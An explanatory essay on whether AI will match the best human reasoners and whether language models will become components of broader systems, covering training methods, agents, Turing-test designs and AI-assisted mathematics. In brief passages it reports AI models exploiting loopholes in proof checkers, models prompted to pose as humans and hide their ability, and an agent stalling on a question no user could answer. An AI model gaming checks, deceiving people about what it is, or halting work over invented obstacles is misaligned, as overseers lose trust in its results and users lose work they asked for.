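# Whether AI will become indistinguishable from the best human reasoning, and whether language models are a subset of a more advanced AI

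## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, most public argument about AI has been about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

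Two predictions about these models often appear together. The first, the parity claim, is that AI will soon reason so well that nobody can tell its work apart from that of the best human thinkers. The second, the subset claim, is that today's language models will become part of a later, more general system, much as the calculator is now part of a phone. Neither claim can be tested until "tell apart" and "part of" are defined.

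### Either claim can be true without the other

The parity claim is about how well AI will perform and when, while the subset claim is about what is inside a machine. We can show that neither implies the other by describing a coherent future for each combination of the claims being true or false.

| | Subset claim true | Subset claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Parity claim true** | Within a few years a broader system with a language model inside it matches the best human reasoners. | Language models reach that level through more of the same training, and no broader system ever absorbs them. |
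| **Parity claim false** | Language models become the language-and-knowledge component of a larger machine, which still falls short of the best humans or takes forty years to match them. | Progress stalls, and researchers start again from a design with no language model in it. |

People do hold the mixed positions. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe the language model as already the core of a larger system, and still argue that such systems miss the highest grade of creativity, the sort that changes the rules of a field instead of working within them. That is roughly the lower left cell. (Their showpiece is a physics result from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that several newer ones have since replaced, so their verdict on the level may have dated. The position is still a consistent one.)

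Writers who discuss AI beyond human level also distinguish how capable a system is from how it is built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists four routes beyond it: scaling up models and data, a new technological paradigm, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. Only the paradigm shift requires a new kind of model. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of AI agents rather than one general-purpose mind. In that case the group as a whole would reach AGI, and each member could be a fairly ordinary language model.

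### Pretraining: predicting the next token

A small multiplication, 17 × 24 = 408, is enough to show how developers make a current system.

Software first cuts text into tokens, the units a language model works with, which are often words or parts of words. Given "17 × 24 =", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

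$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over an enormous body of text, including much of the web. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next.

The usual score for this stage is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then averaging over the text. As an invented example, suppose a half-trained model gives the correct token "408" a probability of 0.1, which adds 2.30 to the sum. If more training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. A lower score is better, and developers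 measure it on text held out of training.

Although nobody programs the rules of multiplication into the model, training favours any internal procedure that gets products right, because that procedure predicts the next token better across millions of sums. The same goes for predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI looks like a collection of many techniques, but that most of them harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

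Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given "What is 17 × 24?", it may well continue with "What is 18 × 24?", since questions often follow one another on worksheets.

### Reinforcement learning: rewarding answers that check out

Further training turns the base model into one that answers questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on this stage, distinguishes the training methods by what judges the model's output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating good examples, without a judge. Preference tuning uses a learned judge, typically a model of what human raters like, which might score a reply that shows the working above one that gives only a number. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary program checks whether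 the answer is right.

That last method did most to create the reasoning models of recent years. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) sets it out compactly. A problem $x$ comes from a training set $\mathcal{D}$, the model with parameters $\theta$ generates an output $y$ (the working and a final answer), and a checking program assigns a reward $r(x,y)$. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to push up the model's average score $J(\theta)$ over all the problems, where each possible output counts in proportion to the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ that the model writes it:

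$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{y}\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

For example, the model might make eight attempts at 17 × 24. Three end in 408 and get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0, so the average is 0.375. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the correct attempts +0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375 (the original version also rescales these numbers). Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If the correct attempts tended to split the multiplication into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, while the wrong ones gave an answer without intermediate steps, the model learns to split the multiplication, although no one told it to.

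Repeating this over many problems produces a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, with showing that such training can bring out self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own working.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that this shortage of reward is worst where a model has had no exposure to a subject or a style of reasoning. So reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to get some attempts right.

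The method also needs a checker. A program can confirm that an answer is 408, but it cannot easily confirm that an explanation of long multiplication would make sense to a nine-year-old. Developers now extend the method to such tasks by having a model grade the output against a written rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these tasks "semi-verifiable". The method still suits mathematics and programming best, because answers there can be checked easily and strictly. This is a reason to be careful about treating success in those fields as representative of reasoning in general.

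### Tools and agents

A reasoning model still only produces text, so developers wrap it in a program that lets it act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness. The harness is the surrounding code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, and tracks the state of the task.

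Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a simple mechanism, the same next-token prediction run in a loop. For the multiplication, the model writes a line of code, `17*24`. The harness runs the code and appends the output, 408, to the model's input. The model then predicts what follows a text that now contains the right answer, and writes "The answer is 408." Since this contains no code to run, the harness returns it to the user. On a longer task the loop may repeat hundreds of times, with a memory that carries notes from earlier rounds. A model that acts in steps like this, using tools and responding to the results, is an agent.

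Agents can also run other agents. Suppose a company wants the arithmetic checked on 24 invoices. One agent can give each invoice to a copy of itself, collect the results, and have another copy recheck any line that looks wrong. Current models can do this, but unevenly. Theo Browne, an early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra whose review Willison (2026) quotes, found that it could bring in many subagents on a long task and manage them pretty well. But two hours into making a new level of the video game Outer Wilds for Browne, it stopped to ask which of two video files one of its own internal reviewers wrote to, a question no user could answer.

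### Benchmarks, and why the score belongs to the whole system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a hundred multiplications like 17 × 24 marked against an answer key. If one model gets 31 right and its successor gets 74, the benchmark has measured a difference between them. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. If every new model scores 99 or 100, for example, the missing point may just be due to a misprint in the key. A saturated benchmark shows that the models have mastered the tasks on it, in this case multiplying two-digit numbers, but not how much else they can do.

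Some people in the field think the industry relies too heavily on these scores. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, regards gains on well-known static tests as little more than optimising performance on narrow tasks, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on his Wall Street Journal interview. These tests include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (a school mathematics competition) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software).

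The model that scored 74 may score 100 when given a code interpreter, with no change to its parameters. The 100 then measures the model and its harness together. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply that knowledge.

The later layers add quite a lot, by two estimates. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and whose base models predict text equally well. Newer systems still scored higher on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Their scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the closed models of the leading companies. The second estimate covers one of those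 companies, OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), interprets OpenAI's own pretraining record as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models, and pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

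The later stages need a good predictor to work on, so none of this refutes Pachocki. But it does make the term "language model" ambiguous. Franceschelli and Musolesi complain that people use it for whole products that are, strictly, applications built around a language model. Van Duijn and colleagues explicitly extend it to large models that handle images and tool commands as well as text. If the term means the trained network, that network is already one component of the products people use, but if it means the whole product, the subset claim is about something that hasn't happened yet.

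### Why people join the claims

Recent progress has been fast enough to make AGI look close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Yet the same systems have obvious gaps, which suggest that something must be added. At MIT on December 3, 2026, DeepMind chairman Hassabis said that AGI may be only a few years away, but that current models lack consistency, since they still slip on basic questions, and originality, since they could not have come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis (虎嗅网, *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈*, 2026). *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (AI科技大本营, 2026) reports his view, from June, that text and code alone will not lead to AGI because intelligence has to understand the physical world.

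The two claims are consistent, but the reasons for them are in some tension. Rapid improvement in current methods would be some evidence that they need nothing added, and deep gaps in those methods would be some evidence that AI is not so close to matching the best human reasoning. Someone who believes both claims for these reasons must therefore also assume that the missing pieces are few and that researchers will find them soon. That assumption needs separate evidence, which rapidly rising benchmark scores do not provide.

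The parity claim comes first. Judging it requires a standard for "indistinguishable", a comparison of current systems with the best human reasoners, and a measured rate of improvement with a defensible way to extend it, checked against how accurate forecasters have been so far. The subset claim comes second because it concerns a system more general than today's, and it is hard to say what such a system would have to add before knowing where today's fall short. Judging this claim requires defining "part of", examining systems that already contain a language model, and asking whether each proposed successor would keep one.

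## What would count as indistinguishable from the best human reasoning

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the CEO of chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

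The parity claim has the same problem. To test whether an AI is "indistinguishable from the best human reasoning", someone has to decide who the humans are, who judges, how long the judges get, what tasks they set, and whether they compare only the answers or the reasoning as well. AI passed in 2025 under one set of these choices but may not pass for many years under another.

### Turing's imitation game

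Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed the best-known test in 1950. He wanted to replace the question "can machines think?" with something people could observe. He started from a parlour game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, then replaced one of the players with a machine. In the standard version, the judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick out the person.

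This design is attractive because a judge can bring up almost any subject and follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. But Turing left most of the details open. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* criticizes him for not specifying how many observers the machine must convince, what qualifications they need, or how long they get. He did predict that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, and people have often treated the remaining 30% as the pass mark. That is a low bar, since judges who are right 70% of the time can usually spot the machine, while judges who were only guessing would be right 50% of the time.

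The hidden person in Turing's test could also be anyone, so even a clear pass would show only that the machine resembles a person, not that its reasoning matches the best human reasoning.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Judges did no better than chance in experiments first released in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. In each game, one participant acted as the judge and used a split screen to message two hidden witnesses, another participant and an AI. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human. The software delayed the AI's messages in proportion to their length, presumably so that fast replies would not give the AI away.

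The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was tested with the plain prompt only. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators could recognize a weak chatbot as a machine.

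Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table combines the two groups from the five-minute games. The intervals follow from the published counts if we treat every game as independent.

| AI witness | Minutes | Games in which the judge picked the AI as the human | Share | 95% interval |
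|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 | 185 of 254 | 73% | 67–78% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 5 | 139 of 247 | 56% | 50–62% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 5 | 50 of 141 | 35% | 28–43% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 5 | 47 of 123 | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 5 | 27 of 125 | 22% | 14–29% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 31 of 133 | 23% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 | 89 of 150 | 59% | 51–67% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 15 | 84 of 151 | 56% | 48–64% |

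When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person almost three times out of four. Tripling the time did not help judges identify Llama as the AI, and they could not identify GPT-5 in the longer time either.

A follow-up in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), tried to make the test harder. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because the training data contain much less Finnish than English and because colloquial Finnish differs so much from the written language. They also let the model write its own persona prompt, so that its success would depend less on them. After 36 games of at least three questions each, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were unsure. Colloquial Finnish fooled them, since judges cited it as a sign of a human writer in 23 rounds and were right in only 2.

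### Why success with lay judges says little about expert reasoning

Few of these judges tested how well the witnesses could reason. Of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% included small talk, 50% included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style, such as a witness's typo.

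The table contains even better evidence that the test does not measure reasoning. GPT-4.5's score rose from 35% to 73% when its instructions changed, though its parameters, and so its ability to reason, stayed the same. And GPT-4o, which can write working programs and explain a proof, did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

If anything, the winning prompts make the model hide its reasoning ability. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for itself in Finland gave its aim as "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and included an instruction to avoid understanding everything too quickly and perfectly. Some of the most accurate verdicts in San Diego came from judges who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something. So a model told to reason as well as it can would probably lose this game.

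Jones and Bergen do not think simple tricks explain everything, because the judge always has a real person to compare with. To win, a model must seem more human than about half of the people it plays against. That is a real achievement, and it is worrying for anyone concerned about fraud. But they suggest that models have achieved humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and the evidence supports them.

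Judges with more expertise might notice differences that others miss. Segersven and Henttonen argue that an imitator passes when its fluency exceeds the judges' ability to tell insiders from outsiders. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. Climbers could notice this because of their own climbing experience. By the same logic, it takes a mathematician to notice that a plausible proof is wrong.

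### Longer tests and better-informed judges

Giving judges more time can make the test stricter. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a foundation on the winner's side (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor thought a machine could be brilliant the way a savant is and judges would still tell it apart from a person.

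*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three human "foils" by text, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two foils.

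Two hours leaves room for difficult questions, so a pass would be more impressive than anything in the table above. It would still be little evidence of how the machine compares with the best reasoners, because a committee chooses the judges and foils, and the rules don't require them to have any particular skill. With only three judges, a machine exactly as humanlike as the three foils could also easily miss the ranking condition through bad luck.

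The bet was still undecided in April 2026, and Jones and Bergen's games are far too short to settle it. Barnett (2020) posted the question on the prediction site Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 forecasters there gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), describes a test with better-informed judges and conversations of at least two hours. All the judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails, and they must do their best to expose the machine. The median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029.

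The pass mark, though, is surprisingly low. At least half of the judges have to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI only has to outrank one of them. It could pass even if half of the judges correctly identified it as the AI, which is three times the rate expected from guessing, so a pass would not show that it is indistinguishable from a human. The judges are also experts in AI, which may not help them judge an argument in chemistry.

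### Feigenbaum's test: experts judging experts

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who pioneered programs that imitate specialists, liked the clarity of Turing's test. But he objected that human intelligence has many dimensions and the judge must combine them into a single verdict. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he therefore proposed testing one field at a time, with the best people in that field.

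Suppose the field is astrophysics. The hidden human and the judge are both elite astrophysicists. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The computer succeeds if the judge can do no better than chance at identifying the human.

This test is much closer to the parity claim than any other so far, because it compares the machine with a top performer, and the judge can tell good work from bad and has little reason to make small talk. Asking for explanations lets the judge compare the reasoning as well as the answers. The judge could identify a machine that gave the correct mass of a star but derived it in a way no astrophysicist would accept.

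The test would be hard to run well because elite astrophysicists are few and busy, and they may recognise each other's style. A pass in astrophysics also would not establish parity in law or medicine, so the general claim would need many such tests.

### Hassabis's bar: inventing a theory as Einstein did

Even Feigenbaum's judge mostly sets problems for the candidates to solve. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind set a higher bar in an interview that Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, published in January. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the highest levels of creativity. Solving set problems would not be enough. The system would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures and new theories of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity. In art he wants a new genre and not a pastiche,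 as with Picasso or Mozart. (He also includes physical skill of the kind athletes have, which the parity claim can leave out because it concerns reasoning.)

Kantrowitz objected that anything able to do all this would be superintelligent. Almost no one has ever invented a theory like general relativity, so this standard excludes nearly every human, including nearly every Nobel laureate. Hassabis replied that individual humans have done it, so the architecture of the human brain makes it possible, though rare. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

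The reply answers part of the objection. If the claim is about the best human reasoning, it includes Einstein's, and a machine that could never do what he did would fall short. But Hassabis wants one system to do this in every domain, which no human brain has managed. His standard is therefore the best of humanity combined, which is well above any single person.

It is also hard to turn into a test. Theories on that scale come along perhaps once or twice a century, so nobody can run a hundred trials, and other scientists can take years to recognise them. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the same meeting of "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields, which is a somewhat lower bar. Up to nine people a year win Nobel Prizes in the sciences, so that bar at least gives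 us a group to compare with.

### Failing the test by being too good

An AI can also fail by doing better than the human. Turing anticipated this in his 1950 paper, where the judge asks the hidden player to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and gives the wrong answer, 105,621. A machine that immediately gave the correct answer, 105,721, would have lost the game.

An AI can therefore fail the criterion by reasoning worse than the best humans or by doing things they can't. Judges can recognise it from a gap in its proof, but also from its finishing the proof in four minutes or discussing both Hungarian tax law and orchid breeding at a professional level. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules make superhuman ability easier to detect by barring human foils from using a computer, so any candidate who multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly is the machine.

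Jones and Bergen had the same problem. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is as far from chance as 27% would be. A judge who learned that the more convincing witness was usually the machine could reverse every verdict and be right almost three times out of four. Taken literally, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the humans because it seemed more human than they did. Jones and Bergen consider this reading but reject it because people also differ in how human they seem. That is a fair defence of the model's success at seeming human, but it amounts to replacing "indistinguishable" with "at least as good".

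For reasoning, "at least as good" is usually a better standard than "indistinguishable". Someone who needs a diagnosis or a proof has no use for an AI that waits thirty seconds and then makes a deliberate mistake to seem human. Under the "at least as good" standard, the AI can be better than people, and it fails only if it is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. In a blind comparison, we would ask judges to choose the better answer instead of guessing which one a person wrote.

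In forecasting, "indistinguishable" can describe scores rather than reasoning. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an announcement that AI agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on one benchmark, "in the sense that they are statistically indistinguishable" from them. This means that the scores were too close to separate, not that a judge tried and failed to tell who had made which forecast. An AI could achieve such scores with a style of reasoning that no human would mistake for a colleague's.

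The looser standard also has a weakness, because an average can hide strange failures. Suppose an AI beats the best specialists on 95 problems out of 100, but on the other five makes an error that a first-year student would catch. Its average may well be better, but most people would hesitate to say it reasons as well as the best humans. An imitation test would expose such an AI, since one absurd answer is enough to identify it. A good test of the parity claim should therefore score the quality of the AI's work, with no penalty for being better than the experts, and separately count the errors that no expert would make.

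### Whether equal answers show equal reasoning

If an AI passed Feigenbaum's test in every field, some philosophers would still deny that it reasons as the experts do. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers might convince a native speaker, although the person understands none of them. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next one.

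Turing's answer was roughly that we judge other people by their behaviour too, so if we cannot tell a machine from a human, we have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Segersven and Henttonen reply that fluent conversation takes more competence than the objection assumes. If there are ten sensible choices for each of the next hundred words, the table in Block's machine needs $10^{100}$ entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, so this does not refute him. But it means any real machine that passes a long test works out most of its answers by some more compact method.

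The parity claim is about whether anyone can tell a model's work from the best human work, so it doesn't depend on whether that method counts as "understanding". Memorisation is the practical concern, because a model trained on a problem may reproduce the solution and then fail on a slight variation. Judges should therefore set unpublished problems, change a condition halfway through, and ask for the derivation. A model's written steps may not accurately describe how it reached the answer, just as people's explanations of their own thinking may not, but an expert can still check whether each step follows.

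### How many judgements a test needs

In a blind comparison, expert judges see one answer from a person and one from an AI, and try to pick out the AI's. Their hit rate is the share of judgements they get right, and guessing would give about 50%. If they do no better than that, the AI may be very good, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

To estimate a hit rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of independent judgements has to be

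$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 384.2$$

which rounds up to 385. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of the estimate that gives 95% confidence, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single guess.

That is enough to measure the hit rate, but it is not enough to show that the AI is indistinguishable. To show that, we first choose a margin, say 45% to 55%, and then require the whole uncertainty interval to fit inside it. The usual procedure tests each end of the margin at the 5% level, which is equivalent to fitting a 90% interval inside. We also want a good chance of success, say 80%, when the AI really is undetectable. That takes

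$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 856.7$$

or 857 judgements. Here 1.645 sets the width of the interval, and 1.282 adds enough room for ordinary luck that an undetectable AI gets through 80% of the time. With 857 judgements the interval reaches 2.8 points to each side, so the observed hit rate can be up to 2.2 points away from 50%. With only 385 the interval reaches 4.2 points, leaving 0.8 to spare, and even a perfect imitator would pass only about one time in four.

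Showing that the AI is "at least as good" takes somewhat fewer judgements, because only the lower end of the margin matters. If judges say which answer is better, and the AI passes when we can rule out that they prefer its work less than 45% of the time, the 1.282 becomes 0.842 and 619 judgements are enough.

Existing tests mostly fall short of this. In the Finnish study, 17 of the 33 judges who made up their minds were right. The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 69%, which is consistent with both pure guessing and being right two times out of three. None of the intervals in Jones and Bergen's table fits between 45% and 55% either. The data for GPT-4.5 with the persona show that judges could not reliably find the human, since they were wrong far more often than right. It is unclear whether Llama was slightly more convincing than people in the longer games or equally convincing.

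*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of ten bots in a forecasting tournament by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6.5 points in the humans' favour to 6 in the bots', which is too wide to establish a tie. The professionals had won by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024. The new result rules out a gap of that size, but not one half as large.

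These counts assume that judgements are independent, which they rarely are. If each judge makes ten judgements and these have a correlation of only 0.1, the number needed rises from 857 to more than 1,600. Large numbers are feasible when the tasks are quick. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected 72,191 judgements on tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours, which require no specialist. But in a test of Feigenbaum's kind, if an elite judge interviews both candidates for two hours each, 857 judgements take more than 3,400 hours of the judges' time for a single field.

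## How today's AI compares with the best human reasoners

A full-size version of Feigenbaum's test would take thousands of hours of elite judges' time. The evidence on whether AI matches the best human reasoners comes from quicker comparisons, which differ a lot in who the humans were, who judged and how much people helped the AI.

The most demanding human standard for AI is in mathematics. Mathematicians have often tried for decades to solve a famous open problem, so an AI that solves one has done something the best human reasoners had not managed.

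### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$. A smooth function called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates this number, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error. For some constant $C$ and every $x\ge 2$,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

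There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is about 78,628, so it is off by 130, which is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. Nobody has been able to prove that the error stays this small relative to the square root for all larger numbers.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's language model. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar statement about a wider family of functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from what came before.

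So software did most of the checking, and people mainly had to make sure it was checking the right thing. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to do this on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres reduces his advice to four questions: whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether it gets past the kernel without the help of a bug. Lean has had such a bug, and AI models are known to find loopholes. Outside mathematicians compiled Alpöge's code themselves. Two comparison tools confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis already in Lean's shared library, and several independently written checkers accepted it. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and the library declared "full confidence" in the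 proof, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It is much harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces at length, has him choosing the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and the proof descends from a method that Stepanov used on a version of the problem where polynomials replace whole numbers. To count $N$ points, Stepanov's method builds a nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ that vanishes to order $m$ at every one of them. A polynomial has at most $D$ zeros, counted with their multiplicity, so

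$$N\,m\le D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

A higher order $m$ gives a tighter bound. But orders of vanishing come from differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", operations from a different part of number theory, each of which takes the place of some multiplicity. Claude suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge singled out that suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

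In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have found it alone, since an exceptional mathematician steered it for months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the summer, an unreleased version of Claude failed to solve the problem when a staff member gave it little more than an instruction to make a serious attempt.

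That supports Marcus only slightly. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a determinant that OpenAI announced on October 6, so the summer attempt lacked both Alpöge and one of the starting points. The evidence does show that a human and an AI together did what no human had done in 167 years. Alpöge is a strong number theorist, and his account suggests that he could not have done the last part himself.

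### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Humans had less opportunity to steer the work that OpenAI released on October 6. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model produced 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems (about 9%). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

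Nine per cent of a list of open problems is a lot, but it is unclear how this compares with the best humans, because open problems vary in how much effort people have put into them. Some of these had defeated whole research communities, while others may have had three people think about them for a month. The breadth is easier to interpret, since no mathematician could contribute to so many areas at once.

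A second worry is that a company could try thousands of problems and publish only the ones its AI solves, which may just be the problems that suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this was a reasonable concern until November. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the test case for decades, so it wasn't chosen afterwards for being easy.

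Checking the release has been messier than checking the Riemann proof. Xena says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and that, by mid-November, no one had run the necessary tests on them systematically. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, did download all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent. That leaves open whether they prove what the papers say. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes from Buzzard's post, about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. (Buzzard adds that the corollary is impressive too, and that OpenAI never said the code covered more.)

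### Unique games, 3-SAT and Yang–Mills

The best-known theorem in the October 6 release is the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which needs one of $k$ labels. Every constraint links two variables in such a way that the label of one fixes the label of the other. If some labelling satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find, because one can try each label for a first variable and follow the links from there. The conjecture says that even slight imperfection ruins this. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a number of labels $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

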